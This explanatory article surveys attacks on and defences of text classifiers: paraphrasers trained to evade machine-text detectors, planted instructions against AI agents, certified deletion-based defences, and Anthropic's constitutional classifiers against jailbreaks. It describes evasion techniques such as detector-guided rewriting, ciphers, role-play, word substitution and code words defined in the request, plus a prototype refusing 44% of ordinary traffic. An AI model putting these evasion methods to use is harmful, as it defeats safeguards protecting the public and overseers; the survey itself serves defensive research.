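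A search based on shared words worked better than one based on embeddings, probably because paraphrases keep most names and technical terms. It needed about 50 tokens of text to work well. Increasing the store from 1 million to 15 million outputs reduced recall by 1 percentage point for books but by almost 10 for Wikipedia. A popular chatbot would soon produce far more than 15 million outputs.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, tested the defence with repeated paraphrasing. The search found nearly all of 1,000 machine texts after one paraphrase, but only about 60% after five. The texts also changed more with each paraphrase. In a separate check, people rated 61% of texts at least 4 out of 5 for preserving the content after five rounds with the same paraphraser.

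They also showed how to make the search wrongly flag a person's own writing. Someone asks the language model to paraphrase a student's essay, which puts a close copy in the store. The student's original then matches the copy, and in their test this worked every time. It could also happen by accident, if a student asked a chatbot to polish a draft and then handed in the original.

The company also has to keep its users' conversations, which raises privacy concerns, and the search can't cover models that people run on their own computers.

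### How well any detector can do

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit for detectors that judge a text without such a record. It depends on the total variation distance between human and machine text, or TV. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. For any detector:

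AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV² ÷ 2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of text is 0.5, AUROC can be at most 0.875, and if TV is 0.2, at most 0.68. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of texts. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so its recall can't exceed its false positive rate plus TV. A detector with 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate therefore requires a TV of at least 0.89.

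A paraphraser that imitates human writing well enough reduces the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text and makes every detector of this kind worse. But the theorem doesn't establish how small TV is for real texts. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes another objection, that small differences add up over a longer text or several texts by the same author.

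Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested a paraphraser that imitates a particular person's style. It evaded every detector they tried when the detector judged a single text. When they averaged the scores of several texts, detection recovered with as few as five blog posts, but the paraphraser still evaded detection with 50 Reddit comments.

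A teacher often has several essays by the same student, so this approach is practical. It should also reduce false positives caused by one unusual essay. It won't help a student whose normal style the detector mistakes for a machine's, because the detector will make the same error on every essay.

### Paraphrasers built for evasion

Some newer detectors still work well on text that has been paraphrased in the ordinary way. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, found that such paraphrasing raised the recall of Fast-DetectGPT and of RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphraser. But when they used another detector's scores to guide the choice of words, recall fell sharply for both.

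In *GradEscape*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to evade a detector. The training rewards rewrites that the detector labels as human and penalises changes to the original wording and meaning. An attacker without access to the detector's internals first trains a substitute on the detector's outputs. With 2,000 queries, this worked about 90% as well as full access.

The researchers also attacked two commercial detectors. The table gives the percentage of machine texts that each detector labelled as human.

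| Detector | Type of text | Original | After GradEscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapling | Answers to questions | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Sapling | Wikipedia introductions | 2.6 | 57.8 |
| Scribbr | Answers to questions | 1.8 | 78.5 |
| Scribbr | Academic abstracts | 0.8 | 65.8 |

The queries for each Sapling attack cost about $10. The rewrites scored somewhat worse on automatic measures of readability. Scribbr has since replaced the detector. In other tests by the same researchers, DIPPER evaded detection less than 40% of the time on three of four datasets, although it is almost 80 times the size of GradEscape's model. A model trained against a detector can therefore succeed where a much larger general paraphraser often fails.

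### Paraphrasing human texts as well

Most of these studies alter only the machine texts and compare them with the original human ones. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) alters both. Its main test used 2,160 texts and nine detectors. The table gives results for five of them after one DIPPER paraphrase. The last three columns are percentages, with the threshold set to flag 1% of the original human texts.

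| Detector | AUROC, originals | AUROC, only machine texts paraphrased | AUROC, both paraphrased | Original machine texts flagged | Paraphrased machine texts flagged | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 74 | 68 | 14 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 69 | 59 | 20 |
| Average log probability | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 24 | 21 | 3 |
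| RoBERTa, a trained classifier | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 23 | 19 | 7 |

When the researchers paraphrased only the machine texts, AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, so by this measure the texts looked more machine-like to those detectors. But the improvement disappeared when the researchers paraphrased the human texts too, so the detectors had partly been detecting DIPPER's paraphrasing.

Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20% of the paraphrased human texts. Shill and Nandi count these as false positives, which is right if the original writer is still the author but wrong if the paraphraser is.

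Recall fell for all nine detectors, even those whose AUROC rose. AUROC compares every machine text with every human text, while recall at this threshold depends only on how many machine texts score above almost all the human ones. The paraphrase made the machine texts' scores more alike. This can improve AUROC by raising the scores of texts that had looked human, and still lower recall by pushing some of the most obvious machine texts below the threshold.

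The results therefore contradict the 2023 study less than they seem to. In both, DIPPER reduced recall at a 1% false positive rate, but Binoculars' recall fell only from 74% to 68%, while DetectGPT's fell from 70.3% to 4.6% in the 2023 study. One possible reason for DetectGPT's larger drop is that it works best with access to the model that generated the text, and DIPPER replaces that model's wording with its own.

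The effect of paraphrasing also depends on the paraphraser. In Rivera Soto and colleagues' tests, DIPPER raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.81, but GPT-4o-mini lowered it to 0.59. Shill and Nandi limit their conclusion to a single DIPPER paraphrase and acknowledge that paraphrasers built for evasion still work. DIPPER rewrites a text without feedback from the detector, whereas GradEscape learns which rewrites lower the detector's score.

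Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms worked much better against Binoculars than paraphrasing with DIPPER, reducing the detector's recall from 74% to 30%. A synonym is often less likely than the word the language model picked, so the text becomes less predictable. A paraphraser is itself a language model and tends to put likely words back in.

The model that wrote the text mattered even more for most detectors. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.00 on texts by ChatGPT but only 0.43 on some texts by MPT, an older model. The texts date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may differ for current models.

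### Paraphrasing every text before scoring it

A defender could paraphrase every text before scoring it, since an attacker who adjusts the wording until a text passes can't easily control what the defender's paraphraser will write. Shill and Nandi tested this on 100 human and 100 machine texts, scoring five paraphrases of each with Fast-DetectGPT. AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and from 0.96 to 0.77 when an attacker had already paraphrased the machine texts.

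The average score of the machine texts fell from 4.56 to −0.50, and that of the human texts from −0.24 to −1.68, so the gap between them shrank from 4.80 to 1.18. Fast-DetectGPT measures word choices, and after paraphrasing, most of those choices come from the paraphraser, whoever wrote the original. Reducing inputs to a common form can work in other fields because the payload survives, but here it removes the differences the detector relies on. Some evidence remains, since 0.81 is still well above guessing.

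The paraphrased machine texts scored lower on average than the original human texts, so they looked less machine-like than the human texts did. The direction of the change evidently varies between tests, but paraphrasing can make human and machine texts harder to tell apart whether it raises or lowers their scores.

Meng and colleagues had reported better results with a similar defence, but they also trained a new detector on paraphrased texts. That detector could learn whatever differences remained after paraphrasing, such as those in content. With this defence, attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time on news articles and less than 10% on the other three datasets, except for GradEscape on academic abstracts.

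The defence produced many false positives, even without an attack. The table gives the percentage of human texts flagged by an ordinary detector and by one that paraphrases first.

| Type of text | Ordinary detector | Paraphrasing first |
|---|---|---|
| Academic abstracts | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Answers to questions | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| Wikipedia introductions | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| News articles | 14.8 | 64.3 |

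The researchers suggest that the human and machine news articles differed less in meaning than the other texts did, so the new detector had little evidence to use. An essay that a chatbot wrote from a student's own outline would probably cause the same problem.

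## Defences against rephrasing and their guarantees

A thorough paraphrase may remove every signal that a detector of machine-written text relies on. A rephrased phishing email still asks the reader to click or pay, so a phishing filter still has something to detect. The filter's developers can train it on rephrased examples, or convert interchangeable wordings to one form before it scores an email. Both methods work best against changes the developers have foreseen. A certificate guarantees that no change up to a stated size will alter the filter's decision, including changes nobody has thought of.

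### Training on paraphrases

Padded examples for adversarial training are easy to make by adding words from a list, but paraphrases must vary the wording while keeping the payload. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) trains a detector of machine-written text on paraphrases and discards any whose embedding similarity to the original is below 0.85. Lower thresholds let in paraphrases that changed the meaning, and higher ones left too little variety.

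The examples from Sultana and colleagues show how crude such a limit is. It would reject their pair of sentences with opposite meanings, which scored 0.82, but also the spam rewrite that scored 0.29 and would have worked as well for the spammer as the original. Training a filter under this limit leaves out the freest rewrites, which an attacker can still use.

Pinneri and Louizos use a language model to check that rephrased answers keep their original meaning, then train guard models to give every version of an answer the same verdict. This training needs no labels, so developers can use any collection of chatbot answers. But a guard model that accepts every version of a harmful answer is also consistent, so the method depends on the guard model's verdicts being mostly right before the training.

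In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) tested adversarial training against an attacker who keeps rewriting. They studied AI agents that read emails, web pages and other outside text for a user. An attacker can plant an instruction in such text, for example to send money to the attacker's account. The researchers' detector scores each sentence and deletes the ones it flags before the agent reads the text.

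Whether "Transfer the remaining balance" is suspicious depends on what the user asked for, so the detector uses both an embedding of the sentence alone and the difference the sentence makes to an embedding of the user's request and the whole document. A small neural network turns these numbers into a score.

The researchers compared two kinds of attacked examples:

- **Perturbed embeddings:** they shifted the numbers representing a malicious sentence, within set limits, in a direction that made the network more likely to miss it. The shifted numbers need not correspond to any real sentence.
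- **Paraphrases:** a language model rewrote each malicious instruction three times in each of seven styles, keeping its goal. It received no feedback from the detector.

The detector was tested with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, using two sets of tasks. AgentDojo contains fairly short tasks, some of which had served as patterns for the detector's training data. AgentDyn contains longer tasks, with tools and attack goals that were new to the detector. The fixed attack uses the same template each time. In the adaptive attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites the instruction over six rounds, using the result of each attempt. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, and the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The weights are the share of the training objective that came from attacked examples.

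| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: fixed attack | AgentDojo: adaptive attack | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: fixed attack | AgentDyn: adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 59.6 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 35.1 |
| Detector without adversarial training | 57.6 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Perturbed embeddings, weight 1% | 49.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
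| Paraphrases, weight 1% | 50.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Perturbed embeddings, weight 5% | 44.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Paraphrases, weight 5% | 41.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The detector stopped most attacks even without adversarial training. Giving paraphrases a weight of 1% halved the adaptive attack's success on AgentDojo, and a weight of 5% reduced it to zero. But with the 5% weight, the agent completed only 3% of the AgentDyn tasks, presumably because the detector deleted sentences the agent needed, and deleting too much text can itself stop attacks.

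Whether the lower weight reduces task completion on AgentDyn is uncertain. When the researchers raised the untrained detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of tasks completed fell from 36.7% to 23.3%, even though a higher threshold should delete less. The 36.7% was probably high by chance, in which case 26.1% may not be a real decline.

The two kinds of training gave similar results. Liu and colleagues conclude that perturbing embeddings is useful even when the result corresponds to no real text, and that other established techniques of this kind, including certificates, might also work. Alternatively, both kinds of training may mainly make the detector stricter. Lowering the threshold would do that directly, but the researchers went no lower than 0.25, which reduced the adaptive attack's success on AgentDojo only from 8.0% to 7.3%. Testing much lower thresholds would show how much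 the detector had learned about paraphrases.

Perturbed embeddings did much worse in *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), which attacked classifiers trained with FreeLB, a method of this kind. TextFooler, which replaces words, reduced a spam filter's accuracy from 97% to 51% and a film review classifier's from 94% to 10%. Many of its replacements change the meaning, so these figures overstate the problem, but they are reason enough not to rely on perturbed embeddings alone.

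The right amount of adversarial training also depends on the task. It made banking tasks much safer with almost no drawbacks, but on tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub it had large drawbacks and little benefit. Adversarial training also doesn't help when an attacker works an instruction into a sentence the agent needs, because the detector can only keep or delete the whole sentence.

### Reducing equivalent inputs to one form

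Training a classifier on rephrased variants makes it more likely to treat them alike. Converting the variants to one form before classification guarantees that it will, at least for the variants on the defender's list.

Gimenez and colleagues give the example of two interchangeable Windows functions, CreateFile and CreateFileEx. Suppose a malicious program calls the first ten times and the second twice. If its author replaces seven of the CreateFile calls with CreateFileEx, the counts change from 10 and 2 to 3 and 9, and a detector that uses the counts separately may change its verdict. A detector that adds the counts gets 12 however many calls the author swaps. But it can no longer use the difference between the functions, even if malware favours one of them. ERDALT learns such sums from example attacks.

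For language, the obvious counterpart is a list of synonyms, which would let a filter replace "buy", "purchase" and "acquire" with a single word. But whether two words are synonyms depends on context. "Free" can mean "complimentary", and "complimentary" can mean "flattering", so a filter that merged all the synonyms in a thesaurus would treat a free offer and a flattering offer as the same thing. A filter that merged only words that are interchangeable in every context would merge very few.

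Word lists also miss rephrasings of whole passages. The spam rewrite gave people a different reason to call the same number. No dictionary lists the two reasons as equivalent, because they mean different things and are interchangeable only in that either might get someone to call. A spammer can always invent another reason, so no list of equivalents is complete.

Programs have no complete list of equivalent rewrites either. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. But Windows has a limited number of functions for opening a file, so an expert can go through them, which nobody can do for all the reasons for asking someone to make a phone call.

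A language model could summarise what the sender of each email wants the reader to do, and the filter could classify the summary. Both versions of the spam message would then become something like "get the reader to call a number about their account". This should work better than paraphrasing text before detection did for machine-written text, because the summary keeps the payload. But it offers no guarantee, since the model could summarise two equivalent emails differently or miss the request in one of them.

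The most drastic defence is to ignore the text. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compares a bot detector that uses the text of posts with one that uses only account behaviour. The researchers altered the bots' posts to match human ones in their use of links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters. The text detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the behavioural detector's stayed at 0.981. These changes were fairly mild, and real rephrasing might have hurt the text detector more, but no rewording can affect a detector that doesn't use the text. However, the method needs an account with a history, and a phishing email may come from a new address or a stolen account.

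### Deleting most of the words and taking a vote

Certificates usually cover only attacks that change a limited number of words or bytes. For example, if a text has a certified radius of *r* words in *CluCERT* (2025), replacing up to *r* of its words in any way leaves the verdict unchanged.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, developed a certificate that also covers added and removed content. They tested it on malware, where the tokens are bytes. Their method, randomized deletion, works like this:

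1. Copy the input and delete each token at random with the same high probability, such as 90%.
2. Have an ordinary classifier, trained on such fragments, label what is left.
3. Repeat this many times and take the majority label as the verdict.
4. Use the size of the majority to calculate how many edits could not overturn it.

The fourth step relies on the fact that an edit has no effect on a copy from which the edited token has disappeared. Suppose an attacker changes r tokens, and the method deletes each token with probability p. All the changed tokens disappear from a share pʳ of the copies, so these are the same as they would have been without the attack. In the worst case, every other copy now votes for the attacker. If a share μ of the copies originally supported the verdict, it is safe as long as:

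μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½

With a deletion rate of 90% and a unanimous vote, the verdict survives any six edits, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53, which is above one half. A seventh edit could change it, because 0.9⁷ is 0.48. If only 90% of the copies supported the verdict, the guarantee would cover four edits. In practice the classifier estimates μ from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability, such as 95%.

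RS-Del deleted 99.5% of each program's bytes and still classified 96.5% of programs correctly, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary detector. The median program could withstand any 137 edits, or about 0.06% of the file. Even a unanimous vote would give only 138 at that deletion rate. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median to 688 edits but lowered accuracy to 83.7%.

The researchers also varied how many votes it takes to flag a program. Requiring fewer votes makes a "malicious" verdict harder to overturn but a "harmless" verdict easier to overturn. Lowering the requirement raised the median for malicious programs to 582 edits without reducing accuracy.

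Emails are much shorter than programs, and deleting 99.5% of a 200-word email leaves one word. AdaptDel therefore uses a higher deletion rate for longer texts, so that about the same number of words remain, and never goes below a minimum rate. The table gives results for two minimum rates. Accuracy is in percent, and safe edits are averaged over all texts, counting misclassified texts as zero.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy, no deletion | Accuracy, at least 90% deleted | Safe edits | Accuracy, at least 95% deleted | Safe edits |
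|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 228 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 6.3 | 97.7 | 11.6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2 | 97.9 | 5.7 | 96.2 | 9.6 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 231 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 2.9 | 85.3 | 4.3 |
| Yelp reviews, one to five stars | 134 | 69.3 | 57.0 | 1.0 | 48.4 | 1.4 |

The spam filter lost almost no accuracy when it was given only about a dozen random words from each email. Deleting so many words strengthens the certificate, but the few that remain can't reliably convey what an email asks the reader to do. The filter must be relying on vocabulary typical of spam, which a thorough rephrasing replaces. Where the classifier needs more of the text, as with star ratings, deletion reduces accuracy much more and the certificate covers about one edit.

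Huang and colleagues also measure their certificates by the number of texts covered, which is about 10³⁹ for the median spam test email. This corresponds to only a handful of edits per email, because each edit can introduce any word in the vocabulary.

In practice, AdaptDel resisted attacks better than its certificates guarantee. TextFooler reduced the accuracy of AdaptDel's spam filter only from 96% to 94%, while the accuracy of the filter trained on perturbed embeddings fell from 97% to 51%. But on film reviews, AdaptDel's accuracy fell from 86% to 49%. The researchers limited each attack to 3,000 queries and two hours per text, and counted attacks that ran out of time as failures. This may have favoured AdaptDel, which has to classify many copies of a text to answer each query. Computing a certificate takes 5,000 classifications per text.

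### Erasing tokens and testing what remains

A majority vote protects both the harmful and the harmless verdict, although attackers rarely want a harmless input flagged. The erase-and-check method from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) protects only the harmful verdict, which allows a stronger guarantee. It removes the last token of a chatbot request, then the last two, and so on up to a limit. A safety filter tests the full request and each shortened version, and the method flags the request if the filter flags any of them.

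Suppose an attacker adds eight tokens to the end of a harmful request. After eight removals, the filter checks the original request. If the filter classifies it as harmful, the attack fails, whatever the added tokens were.

The guarantee therefore depends only on the filter's recall on unaltered requests, which the researchers could measure without running any attacks. Recall was 92% for the language model Llama 2, and 100% on 120 requests for a version of DistilBERT trained as a filter. Without erase-and-check, 12 well-chosen tokens were enough to make the DistilBERT filter miss every request.

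When the method erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it correctly passed 97% of harmless requests with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But these were requests like "Describe the life and contributions of Marie Curie." Harmless questions about explosives or computer security would probably cause more false positives, especially since each shortened version gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake.

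The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a request of n tokens and a limit of d added tokens, the number of versions to test grows like this:

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to test |
|---|---|
| At the end | d |
| In one block anywhere | about n × d |
| In k separate blocks of up to d tokens each | about (n × d)ᵏ |
| Scattered anywhere | about nᵈ |

For scattered tokens, checking a harmless request with DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds with a limit of two tokens, 4.59 seconds with four and 28.11 seconds with six. These requests averaged only about 14 tokens. There are about 82 billion ways to remove six tokens from a 200-token email.

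Kumar and colleagues also tried faster versions of the defence that have no guarantee. One version, which tested a random 30% of the shortened copies of each request, caught over 90% of attacked requests with up to 20 tokens added at the end and took about 0.03 seconds per request.

If the attacker adds benign text only at the end, the defender doesn't need a limit on its length, because testing every opening stretch of an n-token input takes only n tests, and one of those stretches is the original request. If the attacker can add text on both sides, the defender has to test every unbroken passage, which takes 500,500 tests for a 1,000-token input. Splitting the text into chunks, as in the guard model experiments, approximates this with fewer tests, but a chunk rarely begins and ends exactly where the harmful passage does.

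The guarantee does not cover rephrasing, because if the attacker replaces even one word of the original request, no shortened version is identical to that request. Kumar and colleagues leave certificates for altered requests to future work.

### Whether attackers stay within the limit

Paraphrases easily exceed these limits. In the example from Przybyła and colleagues, the three small changes to the sentence about food prices take six edits to eleven words. With a minimum deletion rate of 90%, AdaptDel's certificates covered an average of 6.3 edits in an entire email of 228 words, so lightly rewording one sentence nearly reaches the limit.

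Researchers who test watermarks often assume much heavier rewriting. *OpenMarkX* (2025) uses the paraphraser DIPPER with its vocabulary-change setting at 60 out of 100. *SemField* (2026) includes a test in which a paraphraser rewrites a whole document, preserving only its overall meaning.

Better classifiers can't close this gap, as the formula for randomized deletion shows. Certifying a 228-word email against changes to half its words requires that at least half the copies lose all 114 changed words. The deletion rate must then be 99.4%, which leaves the classifier an average of 1.4 words per copy. A longer text doesn't help, because the number of changed words grows with it. Flagging an email when only 5% of the copies vote against it would still leave only about six words.

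A limit on edits can also cover edits that change the meaning. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word but mean opposite things. Deleting the first word of "Don't send us your password" turns a warning into a phishing attempt. A certificate that covers one edit guarantees that both sentences in such a pair get the same verdict, so one of the verdicts is wrong. Some earlier certificates avoid this by allowing only replacements from a list of synonyms, but then the guarantee doesn't cover synonyms missing from the list. The AdaptDel paper calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for meaning.

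Measuring distance between embeddings would not solve the problem, because a limit loose enough to include the spam rewrite would also allow "complete success" to be changed to "complete failure".

Guarantees that cover only a limited number of words or tokens are no better suited to attacks that overpower a classifier with benign content. The guard model tests used up to 32,768 words of filler, and a spammer with no access to a naive Bayes filter needed 112 good words. A certificate for 12 words or 20 tokens would not cover either attack. It would be more useful against a spammer who has found the nine good words that most affect a filter, because that spammer would have to add more words.

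One argument for guarantees that cover only small changes is that large changes are harder for attackers to make. *RS-Del* points out that many attacks on malware detectors make one small change at a time and check that the program still works, so more edits mean more work. Small changes can also be enough to evade detection. When *RS-Del* tested a set of detection rules used in the industry, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. Similarly, *CORE-BREW* (2026), which presents a text watermark, calls moderate edits the "practically relevant regime" and makes no claim about arbitrary rewriting.

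This is a fair argument for small, step-by-step edits to programs. But in the RS-Del paper's tests, which put no limit on edits, four of six published attacks went well beyond the distance the certificates could cover. RS-Del still outperformed the ordinary detector against four of the six, so it offers some protection beyond its guarantee.

The number of edits is also a poor measure of how difficult an attack is. Gimenez and colleagues note that victims don't look at a program's code, so attackers lose little by making malware larger. Free tools can add whole sections to a program automatically, while removing a single imported function may require the source code, which criminals who rent malware often don't have. A limit on the number of bytes changed wrongly treats adding a section as harder than removing the function.

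A language model can reword a whole email for about the same price as a sentence, and the attack by Sultana and colleagues cost only a few cents per text. *OpenMarkX* tested an attacker with access to the watermark detector who generates eight rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest score. The detector caught only 3% of these watermarked texts at a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

Larger changes have other drawbacks for the attacker. Two thousand visible extra words make an email look absurd, and a chatbot service may charge for long inputs or reject them. Heavy rephrasing can also remove details the attack needs to work. The number of edits doesn't measure that risk, because a scam can survive a complete rewrite but fail if one digit of its phone number changes.

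## Judging a request together with its answer

A spam filter has to judge a message before the recipient responds, but a safeguard on a chatbot can also judge the response. A smuggler might ask a chatbot how to get parrots through customs and present the question as research for a novel. The request may contain nothing a guard model has learned to recognise, but a helpful answer still has to explain how to do it. The attacker also has less control over the answer than over the request, because the chatbot writes the answer.

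### Training classifiers from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses this extra evidence to protect its Claude models from universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field, such as chemical weapons. Someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps. In the paper's simplified model of a 50-step project, cutting the chance of completing each step from 95% to 77% makes the project tens of thousands of times less likely to succeed. The model assumes that one failed step ends the project, so it exaggerates the effect if people can try again.

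The researchers train the classifiers on examples written by language models. They start with a constitution, a list of rules in plain English for what the chatbot may and may not help with. For instance, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. Language models then translate or paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known attacks. If a new kind of attack appears, the researchers can change the rules and generate more examples.

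The system has an input classifier for the request and an output classifier for the answer. After each token the chatbot writes, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this score reaches the threshold. As with maximum pooling, later harmless text can't undo that decision, but harmless text earlier in the answer could still lower the score, because each score depends on the whole answer so far. Some harmful information could get out before the system stops the answer, but this happened in only about 1% of attempts in an automated test.

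### Testing the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and an estimated 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000, and spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. When answers had to be about as detailed as that model's, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports.

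The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, which made it impractical. A system that blocks so much will also stop many attacks. An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points compared with the chatbot without classifiers, and used 23.7% more computation. In an automated test, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

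Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public test in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with innocuous ones.

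The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as participants found them.

### Overpowering a grader

In the 2025 bounty programme, a language model graded each answer against a rubric for that question, which listed key information that a model without safeguards usually provides. An answer got points for each item it covered, and it passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the unprotected model.

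Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports relied on innocuous rewording and very long outputs. Participants got past the input classifier by replacing dangerous terms with harmless or vaguer ones. But this could change the meaning of the request, and the chatbot often answered the vaguer question. When the researchers read some of the answers that had passed, they found related information without the detail and context that someone would need to act on it.

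Long outputs gained points because of their length. Suppose a rubric has ten items and an answer needs four of them to pass. If each paragraph of general technical text has a 5% chance of mentioning any given item, one paragraph earns half a point on average, but twenty earn 6.4. A twenty-paragraph answer can therefore pass even if no part of it would help anyone build a weapon.

The extra text therefore worked on the grader rather than the safeguard. A rubric that only adds points is monotone, like the malware detectors that padding can't defeat. Here that property helped the attackers because they wanted a high score, whereas malware authors want a low one.

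The researchers' view that these answers were much less useful rests partly on their own reading, and a rubric can miss harmful information that isn't on its list. But another result supports their view. When they gave a random tenth of the programme's prompts to a model with neither safety training nor classifiers, only about 16% produced an answer that passed. The rest probably failed because the participants had changed what the questions asked for.

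Success rates are hard to compare between tests. Against models with safety training but no classifiers, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time on the prompts from the programme, but 86% of the time in the automated test. The automated test included only prompts that had worked on a model without safety training, and it used different questions and a different pass mark.

Relative to the same kind of model without classifiers, the prototype stopped about 96% of the successful attacks and the improved version about 95%. Comparing only the rates with classifiers makes the prototype look almost nine times as good, because 0.5% of attacks succeeded against it on the programme's prompts and 4.4% succeeded against the improved version in the automated test.

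The choice of grader can also distort a comparison that uses identical prompts. A safeguard that cuts long answers short will lower their rubric scores, even if the missing text was harmless. For the automated test, the researchers also required a language model to confirm that the output answered the original harmful question, which should exclude many answers that score points only because they are long.

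### One classifier for the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in judging requests and answers separately. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text and have the model put them together. An attacker can also have the model disguise its answer, for example with code words defined in the request. The answer then looks harmless to the output classifier, because the definitions appear only in the request.

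These tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions without them, but only 32% and 49% with two different tricks. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers might find tricks that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the request and then, as the chatbot writes its answer, judges that answer in light of the request. An input classifier trained in the usual way could do this. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair because it used a larger model to check the answers.

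The next version was a cascade, built to use less compute. A smaller classifier checked every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a larger one. In the final system, an activation probe does the first check and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the verdict depends on a weighted average of both scores. The two work well together because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the larger classifier's than those of a second ordinary classifier did.

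The table compares the four systems. An attack is high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Costs are relative to the system with separate classifiers.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Test queries | Attacks per million queries | Relative cost (%) | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073 |
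| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The exchange classifier more than halved the rate of high-risk attacks, but the number of attacks was very small. If it had been no harder to defeat than the separate classifiers, testers would still have found two or fewer attacks about a quarter of the time.

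The combined results for the three newer systems are better evidence. Testers found 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time. However, this calculation assumes that all queries were equally skilled attempts, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions over the course of testing.

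Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Anthropic says the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Some of the reduction in compute came from newer models and better engineering rather than from the cascade.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate, measured over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the separate classifiers refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the drop came before the change to judging requests and answers together.

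### What developers have reported since

OpenAI also uses a cascade, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage checks the topic, such as whether a conversation is about biology. Softening a request doesn't get it past such a check as long as the topic remains recognisable. But the second stage has to examine many innocent conversations about biology.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls in over 99% of cases. The figure shows that a developer can train a classifier against a known attack, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles an unfamiliar one.

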